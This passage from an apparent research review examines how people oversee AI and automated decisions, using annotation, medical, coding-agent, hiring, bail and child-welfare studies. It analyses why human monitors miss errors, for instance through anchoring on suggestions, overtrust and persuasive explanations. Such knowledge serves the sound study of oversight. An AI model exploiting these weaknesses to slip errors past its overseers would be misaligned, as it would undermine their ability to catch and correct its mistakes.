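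The suggestions strongly affected the labels. Majorities of annotators working unaided chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4, one of the two models, had assigned to the New York quotes. When GPT-4's suggestions were on the screen, majorities chose 81% to 87% of those themes. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes when unaided and on 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. Unaided annotators applied one theme, "basing decisions on data", to 4 of the 200 quotes, while annotators who saw a list of suggestions applied it to 19.

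The researchers then scored the models against these labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, the other model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons. An audit that shows checkers a model's answer and then uses their verdicts to measure the model's precision could overstate that precision in the same way.

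These questions have no answer key, and unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, so the suggestions may have improved some of the labels. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports an earlier experiment that gives this possibility some support. Groups that saw suggestions agreed with each other more and were more accurate than a group that did not. They accepted between 68% and 73% of the suggestions, with almost no change between two rounds, and corrected many of the model's errors. The paper concludes that people remain critical when the suggestions are good. The steady acceptance rate is weak evidence for this, since people could steadily accept the wrong suggestions, but the higher accuracy is more persuasive.

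If several people have judged each item, researchers can try to correct for the influence of a suggestion afterwards. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) does this for annotators who accept a proposed category too readily. It subtracts an allowance for automatic acceptance from the share of people who accepted the category, then rescales the remainder. With a hypothetical allowance of 40%, a category that 70% of people accepted would get a corrected value of about 50%. The result depends on choosing a sensible allowance, and the method can't identify which acceptances were careless.

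### Marking the uncertain cases

A reviewer's attention is limited, so it may help to show where a model is most likely to be wrong. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested this on 120 people who adjusted boxes that a model had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in street photographs. Half of the participants saw box borders coloured on a scale from blue, where the model was confident of the box's position, to red, where it was not. Their instructions were to pay particular attention to the red boxes but to check every box.

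The researchers scored each box by its overlap with a reference box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The model's own boxes averaged 86.9%. Participants raised this to 88.28% without the colours and 88.98% with them, so the colours increased the improvement from review by about half. Participants who saw the colours were also 7.2% faster, taking 24.8 seconds per photograph instead of 26.7.

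The evidence for the gain in speed is fairly weak, because it was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for an improvement but not for a slowdown. The gain in quality was no longer significant across the full set of photographs once the researchers controlled for the initial quality of the model's boxes. It remained significant for the harder photographs, where guidance would be expected to help most.

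The colours worked by shifting participants' effort towards the uncertain boxes. Without colours, participants edited boxes with uncertain positions less often than the others, but with colours they edited uncertain boxes more often and confident ones less often. This saves time if the model's confidence is justified, but a reviewer may miss an error in a blue box because the colour makes it look safe. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn of this risk and suggest asking people to check some confident boxes occasionally, but they did not measure how many errors participants missed in blue boxes.

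Flagging training data carries a stronger form of the same risk, because a reviewer who receives only the flagged labels never sees errors in the unflagged ones.

### Four ways to arrange a review

In **blind relabelling**, the reviewer doesn't see the recorded label or the model's answer. Schroeder and colleagues effectively tested this with their unaided group. Their results show that blind labels can differ greatly from labels made with suggestions, but not which are better.

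People who label texts without seeing earlier labels still overlook things. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts this way and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed in discussion, 69% changed in the same direction, which the authors take as a sign that contradictions in a text are easy to miss.

A milder version hides only the model's answers. The annotator who checked photographs for Guo saw the recorded labels but no model output. On the test items with known answers, this annotator missed 4 of 14 errors and rejected none of the correct labels. But the published rates imply that there were only about 14 correct labels. Someone who wrongly rejects 10% of correct labels would still have a 23% chance of rejecting none of 14, and a 10% rate was enough to damage the mostly correct dataset in the example above.

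The same annotator marked 28% of items as unclear. Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, recommend letting annotators do this, because people who have to choose a category may guess or fall back on their biases. Their advice comes from running a large annotation project, not from an experiment.

**Choosing a label instead of approving one** is meant to prevent automatic agreement. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency in which people review an AI's verdicts on the answers of chatbots and other applications. Reviewers see the AI's verdict but must select their own from a list, so agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing. This was not the case for the participants who had to type in a correct emissions figure.

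Eight people tried the tool in a pilot, which did not compare it with a version that let them simply approve labels. The experiment on conversation themes suggests that having people choose labels is not enough to prevent the model from influencing them. Annotators who saw a plain list of suggestions had to select every theme themselves, and their labels still moved far towards the model's. Reviewers may be less easily led if they can't tell which label came from the model. In *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), researchers showed six colleagues the dataset's label and the model's label in random order for a similar reason, but they did not test what difference the order made.

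**Random re-checks** measure the quality of a review. *GAZE* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-labelling system that sends a fixed share of the items one reviewer accepts to another, who checks them blind. The paper gives figures for the time the system saves but not for the errors these checks find.

Re-checking only accepted items would also miss overcorrections, since those are among the items that the reviewer changed. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a set of tasks for testing AI systems on software security, found similar mistakes. Pairs of reviewers checked 90 of the audit's 1,400 verdicts without seeing the originals. They kept 88 and changed two, both of which had reported a fault in a sound task. The sample deliberately included extra verdicts that reported faults. Both mistakes came from a group of 149 verdicts, of which the reviewers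 had checked 25. Scaling up that group's error rate gives about 12 wrong verdicts among the 1,400, or 0.85%. According to the paper, this isn't an upper limit, because groups in which the reviewers found no mistakes may still contain some.

**Showing a conflicting example** gives the reviewer a reason why a label was flagged. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for data that arrives one example at a time. The method flags a new example if the model gives another label a probability at least 0.2 higher than it gives the recorded label. It then searches the training examples that carry the model's predicted label, using influence functions to find the one that most lowers the probability of the recorded label.

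Suppose a new image of a digit is labelled "1" but the model predicts "7". The reviewer sees it beside an older image labelled "7". If the older image is a 7, the new label is probably wrong. If the older image is a mislabelled 1, the new label may be right and the old one needs correcting. The reviewer can change either label or both, so the method can also find older errors in the training data.

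In tests on five datasets with 20% planted errors, the method found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with about 50% for the alternatives. Only about 5% of the pairs contained no wrong label, partly because the error rate was 20% and each pair included two labels. A program supplied the right answers, so the tests don't show whether seeing the pair helps a person judge. A conflicting example might make an error obvious, or it might lead a reviewer to reject a correct but unusual label.

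### From suggested labels to flagged ones

Most of these experiments tested AI suggestions, but a reviewer of training data usually sees a label that someone has already recorded and an algorithm has flagged as doubtful. A reviewer who trusts the algorithm too much will leave its wrong suggestions in place (undercorrection) but change correct labels that it flags (overcorrection). The advantage that Beck and colleagues found for people sceptical of AI might therefore disappear with flags, because sceptics could dismiss valid ones.

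Other findings should carry over more easily. Extra work probably discourages people from changing a label, whether a model or a person made it. In both cases, an error is hard to spot if only someone who knows the rules can recognise it.

In *Help the machine to help you*, Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) tested the flagging of suspect answers with students at the University of Trento. For three weeks, an app prompted the students every half hour to report where they were. A separate model for each student learned to predict the answers from phone sensor data. In the second and third weeks, when the model predicted with high confidence a different location from the one reported, the app prompted the student that evening to say whether the prediction was correct.

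On most days, more than half of these questions went unanswered, partly because phones were offline or students replied too late. When students answered, they accepted the model's label 25% of the time, kept their original label about 60% of the time, and gave a third answer in the remaining 15% or so.

The models that challenged students' answers performed no better than versions that never did. Earlier tests of this approach had replaced the user with a program that was always available and gave objective answers. The result in Trento shows how much such tests can leave out. But only 58 students sent any data, and many sensor readings were missing. Bontempelli and colleagues also treated the students' own answers as correct, so they could not tell how often the students were right to reject a challenge. They suggest that some students may have rejected the model's labels out of frustration.

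The annotators at Uber AI Solutions, by contrast, accepted 82% of the flags on their work. Those flags cited written rules the annotators were supposed to follow, while the students were answering questions about their own whereabouts, which they probably knew better than the model did. Both groups were judging their own labels. People who review someone else's labels have less reason to defend them and often know less about how they were made, so either result could be a poor guide to how such reviewers behave.

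None of the experiments described here measured the effect of a flag on such reviewers. To do that, experimenters would have to randomly flag both labels they knew were right and labels they knew were wrong, then compare reviewers' verdicts on the same labels with and without flags.

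## Controlled experiments on people who oversee automated decisions

People who oversee single decisions can accept a machine's output without enough checking. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to undercorrection. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject or discount output that deserves more weight, and it leads to overcorrection. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that automation bias leads people either to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out.

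### What an average can hide

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with help.

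| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 87 right answers. The average would have been the same if they had corrected 87 mistakes and made no new ones.

To separate wrongly rejecting the model's answer from wrongly accepting it, Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right. Physicians adopted the model's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 65% of the cases where they were right. They were not following the model blindly, but they made the wrong choice in about a third of each type of case.

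The published counts also imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored five points higher by accepting all its answers. However, these were written questions, and the physicians had no information about the patients beyond what the model was given.

An accurate adviser also makes automation bias hard to measure, because the advice is seldom wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 that addressed this problem by adding errors to the advice. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference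 of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used them, according to NEJM Clinician. Because both groups had access to ChatGPT, the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

People who oversee AI agents have more to check, because agents carry out whole tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with some knowledge of Python supervise a coding agent on six small tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases,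 they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right.

### The ability to spot errors and the readiness to intervene

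Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, can describe both failures together. Each output looks suspicious to the overseer to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some of them look fine, and some right outputs look odd. **Sensitivity** is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The **threshold** is how suspicious an output must look before the overseer intervenes.

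*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

sensitivity = z(share of wrong outputs changed) − z(share of right outputs changed)

threshold = −½ × [z(share of wrong outputs changed) + z(share of right outputs changed)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A negative threshold means the overseer intervenes readily.

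The table shows three invented overseers who all have a sensitivity of about 1.5 and differ only in their thresholds. In this example, each decision has two possible outcomes.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs changed | Right outputs changed | Accuracy if half the outputs are wrong | Accuracy if a tenth are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes readily | 90% | 40% | 75% | 63% |
| Intervenes less readily | 60% | 10% | 75% | 87% |
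| Rarely intervenes | 25% | 1.4% | 62% | 91% |

When half of the outputs are wrong, the first two overseers are equally accurate, although one mostly overcorrects and the other mostly undercorrects. When a tenth are wrong, leaving every output alone gives 90% accuracy. Only the overseer who rarely intervenes does better, and that overseer still misses three quarters of the errors.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each mistake costs. An overseer should intervene when the signs of trouble in an output are more typical of wrong outputs than of right ones by at least this factor:

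(share of outputs right / share wrong) × (cost of changing a right output / cost of leaving a wrong one)

If 90% of outputs are right, and changing a right output is as harmful as leaving an error, the factor is 9. If leaving an error does nine times as much harm, as it might with a missed cancer, the factor is 1. An overseer with the sensitivity in the table should then change 22% of the right outputs to catch 78% of the wrong ones, so a high rate of needless changes does not prove algorithm aversion.

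A person who follows a machine is not necessarily showing automation bias. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a rational person who works with a warning system uses two thresholds for intervening, a lower one after an alert and a higher one without an alert. The difference between the thresholds is a bias only if it is larger than the machine's reliability justifies.

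The physicians in the dermatology experiment seem to have shifted their threshold in this way. Here, intervening means rejecting the model's answer, and we count only disagreements in which one side was right. Physicians who thought none of the cited sources supported the model rejected 92% of its wrong answers and 66% of its right ones. When they thought at least one source did, they rejected 35% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. By the formulas above, the threshold was −0.9 without apparent support and 0.6 with it. Sensitivity was 1.0 without apparent support and 0.3 with it, but some of these percentages come from only 23 to 25 answers, so the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

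The model was right on 93% of questions where most raters saw support in its sources and on 66% of the others, so part of the shift was justified. But there is no sign that the sources made physicians better at recognising the model's mistakes. The experiment also did not assign supportive sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

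Studies that report only accuracy will miss shifts in people's decision thresholds. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to compare AI that recommends a decision with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses. It reports that people who had help weighing hypotheses kept thresholds similar to those of people with no AI help.

A threshold can also move when the overseer is an AI model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five models restaurant recommendations to check, some with a longer account of the checks supposedly already done. The models caught nearly every planted error regardless of the account's length. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most affected model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%.

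Signal detection theory covers only part of an overseer's job. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a detection task but list separate requirements for intervening, including the opportunity and resources to stop or change what the system does. Most laboratory experiments meet these requirements automatically, since a participant who disagrees with the system can pick another answer.

### Whether people and AI do better together

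Two large reviews by the same three researchers pool results from experiments that compare people working alone with people working with AI. Both reviews report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of results within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone cover generative AI, such as language models. Their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covers experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI.

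| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The two reviews agree even though they share almost no studies. On average, AI improves people's performance, but people and AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone. In the 2026 review, the second finding is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents did that review's searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each step. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

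Results varied greatly between experiments, and the 2024 review found that they depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Combining the two beat either alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in that review used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate on two of them, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which in signal detection terms means they have higher sensitivity.

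This explanation is plausible, and discouraging for oversight of models that already outperform their overseers. But Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation may have legal, ethical or safety reasons not to automate a decision fully, in which case the fair comparison is with people working unaided rather than with the better partner alone.

Medical trials with language models follow a similar pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran an early trial with 50 physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians with access to the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more recent trial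 by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved with AI help, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Oversight without extra information

A person who has only the information the model used has no obvious way to know when to change its output. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested oversight under these conditions in *Putting a human in the loop*. In 2021 they asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a national mathematics test. For each pupil, participants saw a profile with nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose to receive an estimate from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

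For 108 participants, the estimate they chose automatically became their prediction. The other 184 could adjust it first, which made them more willing to use the model. They chose it over another person's estimate 73% of the time, compared with 66% for those who couldn't make adjustments. They also felt more confident in their predictions.

But participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors than those with smaller ones, and when they did, they made smaller changes. This is probably because the largest errors were for pupils whose results were unusual for their profiles, so the estimates would have looked sensible to someone who saw only the profiles.

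The results may not generalise well to overseers who receive feedback, since participants never learned how any pupil had actually done. They also don't show that people in general prefer algorithms to their own judgement, because participants were choosing between two sources of advice. But they suggest that offering people control can make an algorithm more acceptable without improving its decisions.

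### Information that only the person has

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of an overseer's additional information. They hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with four sets of information: the image alone, the image with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had seen only images. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

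The clinical history improved the radiologists' readings. The AI's probabilities did not improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The AI dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how current systems would compare. How the radiologists used its advice is still relevant. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, and their readings got better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. These two effects roughly offset each other.

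Agarwal and colleagues compared these changes with the ones a person would make if they combined the two sources of information correctly, and found two mistakes. The first was that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. That alone could not have made the advice harmful, because good evidence helps a little even when it is underweighted.

The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives odds of 3 to 1. A radiologist who treats these as separate pieces of evidence multiplies the odds and gets 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But both opinions are based on the same shadow, so the odds should stay close to 3 to 1, or 75%.

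Overseers who see the same file as the model are especially prone to this mistake. Their agreement with the model may feel like confirmation when both judgments rest on the same reading of the same evidence. A clinical history that the AI was not given is a more useful check because it is a separate source.

### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory adviser

Human oversight is often expected to prevent discrimination as well as inaccuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested this on 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking from Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game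 in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told each group with an AI how it treated gender and nationality, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

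The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

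The grades still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led professionals to favour men and discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, and professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. People can therefore give an algorithm too little weight and still adopt its biases.

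In later interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. The experiment had paid them for picking productive or trustworthy applicants, not for avoiding discrimination, so some may have understood the warning and decided that fairness was not their job.

### Remedies that change the readiness to intervene

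Warnings mainly shift an overseer's threshold for overriding the AI. A general reminder that the AI may be wrong does not help an overseer recognise which outputs are wrong, so it can reduce undercorrection only by increasing overcorrection. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that measures against automation bias could lead overseers to discount good advice. More overcorrection may be acceptable if the AI's errors are common or very harmful. In the hiring and lending experiment, warned professionals followed the generic AI no less often than the fair one, but there was no unwarned group, so we cannot tell whether the warning had any effect.

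Seeing a clear failure may work better than a warning, but the effect seems to fade quickly. In the experiment with the coding agent, some tasks contained an error that the automatic checks caught. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it appeared in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the two sets of cases differed in more than task order, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

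Another approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong support harmed their judgements more when they saw it before making their own judgement than after. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that this kind of procedure reduces over-reliance.

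Overseers who make their own judgement first can compare it with the machine's answer. This may help them notice disagreements, but it doesn't settle who is right. The dermatologists all answered alone first, and they still abandoned a right answer in about a third of the cases where the model contradicted it. Judging first also takes time, because the overseer has to do the whole task even when the machine has already done it well.

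### Remedies meant to improve the ability to spot errors

Explanations are meant to show why an output is right or wrong, but the evidence that they raise sensitivity is mixed. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. Their 2026 review found that people gained more when the AI's output came with explanations (p = 0.002), but it did not assign explanations at random, and the experiments that used them may have differed in other ways. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports that even without explanations, participants followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones, so people already have some sensitivity.

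Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation's value seems to depend on whether it makes the answer easier to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task oneself. A proof or a quotation from a rule can make verification easy, but a heat map on an X-ray often doesn't, because the radiologist must still read the X-ray to know whether the highlighted area is diseased.

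Better displays do not always make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Training in the use of AI is popular, but there is limited evidence that it helps. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether they would have done even worse without the course. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says that training overseers and showing them confidence scores have inconsistent benefits.

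Knowledge of the task itself looks more promising. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment on mammograms in which expertise helped but did not prevent errors. Researchers gave 27 radiologists invented suggestions and told them they came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

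Feedback might also help. Participants in the coding experiment saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

### Sending only some cases to people

An organisation can change which cases people see instead of trying to make them better overseers. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best arrangement for chest X-rays, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. They allowed three options for each case: the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides with the AI's help. In most cases, the best option was for either the AI or the radiologist to decide alone. Combining the two would have been best far more often if radiologists had used the AI's information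 correctly.

This supports routing cases, but the researchers calculated it from experimental data and did not run a clinic this way. The reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues offer some further support. In 2024 they found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By 2026, dividing the work was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and with better results than the better of the two partners achieved alone. As with explanations, the comparison was not randomised.

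Some systems restrict people's choices within a case instead. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* mentions tasks in which decisions became more accurate when people had to choose from a set of answers the system proposed. The restriction prevents some bad overrides but also stops an overseer from choosing the right answer when the system has left it out.

Routing has a similar weakness. If the AI decides alone whenever it is confident, nobody sees its confident mistakes unless the organisation also has people check a random sample of the automated cases without showing them the AI's answers.

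## Field studies of human overseers in working decision systems

Field studies show how people oversee automated decisions under the pressures of real work. Participants in an experiment who wrongly accept a machine's advice lose a small bonus at most, but a judge who releases the wrong defendant may face news coverage of the mistake, and a child-welfare worker who dismisses the wrong call may leave a child in danger. These overseers also have backlogs to clear, supervisors to satisfy and, in some places, elections to win. However, in field studies, often nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

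### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

The clearest example is bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a US city where judges may consider only the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, either of which the researchers call misconduct. An algorithm estimates this risk and recommends release or detention, and the judge can override it. If the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

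Suppose an algorithm would release 80 of 100 defendants. A judge also releases 80, but only 70 of them are people the algorithm would have released. Nine of those 70 commit misconduct, as do three of the other ten, so the judge's misconduct rate is 12 in 80, or 15%. The algorithm's rate depends on the ten people it would have released but the judge detained. If none of them would have committed misconduct, its rate is 9 in 80, or 11%. If all of them would have, it is 19 in 80, or 24%. The court's records can't show how those ten would have behaved if released, so the judge's overrides could have been anything from harmful to very useful.

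The uncertainty is just as large in real data. Angelova and colleagues made the same two extreme assumptions about every detained defendant and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed the range by using the court's rota. Cases go to whichever judge is on shift, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. Some of these judges release nearly everyone, and their cases show what happens when defendants whom stricter judges would detain are released. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and fitted a line, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if everyone were released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at different levels of strictness.

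### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation, and some details that the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges and any signs of mental illness. They generally decided from this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

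Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so the comparison measures how well judges choose whom to release, regardless of how strict or lenient they are. In signal detection terms, it measures their sensitivity rather than their threshold.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but the uncertainty range for that figure is about 41% to 97%.

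The comparison with random release depends on a small difference. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. These figures imply that about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

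The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. It held up under several other methods of extrapolation, and when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence.

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates are too imprecise to identify which judges these were. But luck doesn't fully explain their results, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

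Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers built a model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the algorithm's information. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests that they learned something useful from the information it lacked. The other judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, so whatever else they considered made their decisions worse.

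Those judges gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to stronger ones. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These comparisons are only suggestive, partly because judges were classed as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm.

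Studies of other professions have also found that many overrides do not help. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

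### Call workers who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers another way to study overrides. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. For a time, faulty database queries fed zeros into the tool, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong.

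De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores the workers should have seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the mix of reports they investigated changed. If a child's risk of removal scored 18 or more, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. The share of these high-risk reports that workers investigated rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards.

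They also resisted many wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked.

Later investigations suggest that the workers were detecting real risk. Among the reports they investigated with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for the family more than half the time when the displayed score was too low, and 15% of the time otherwise. But the missing-outcome problem also applies here, because nobody visited the families whose reports the workers dismissed.

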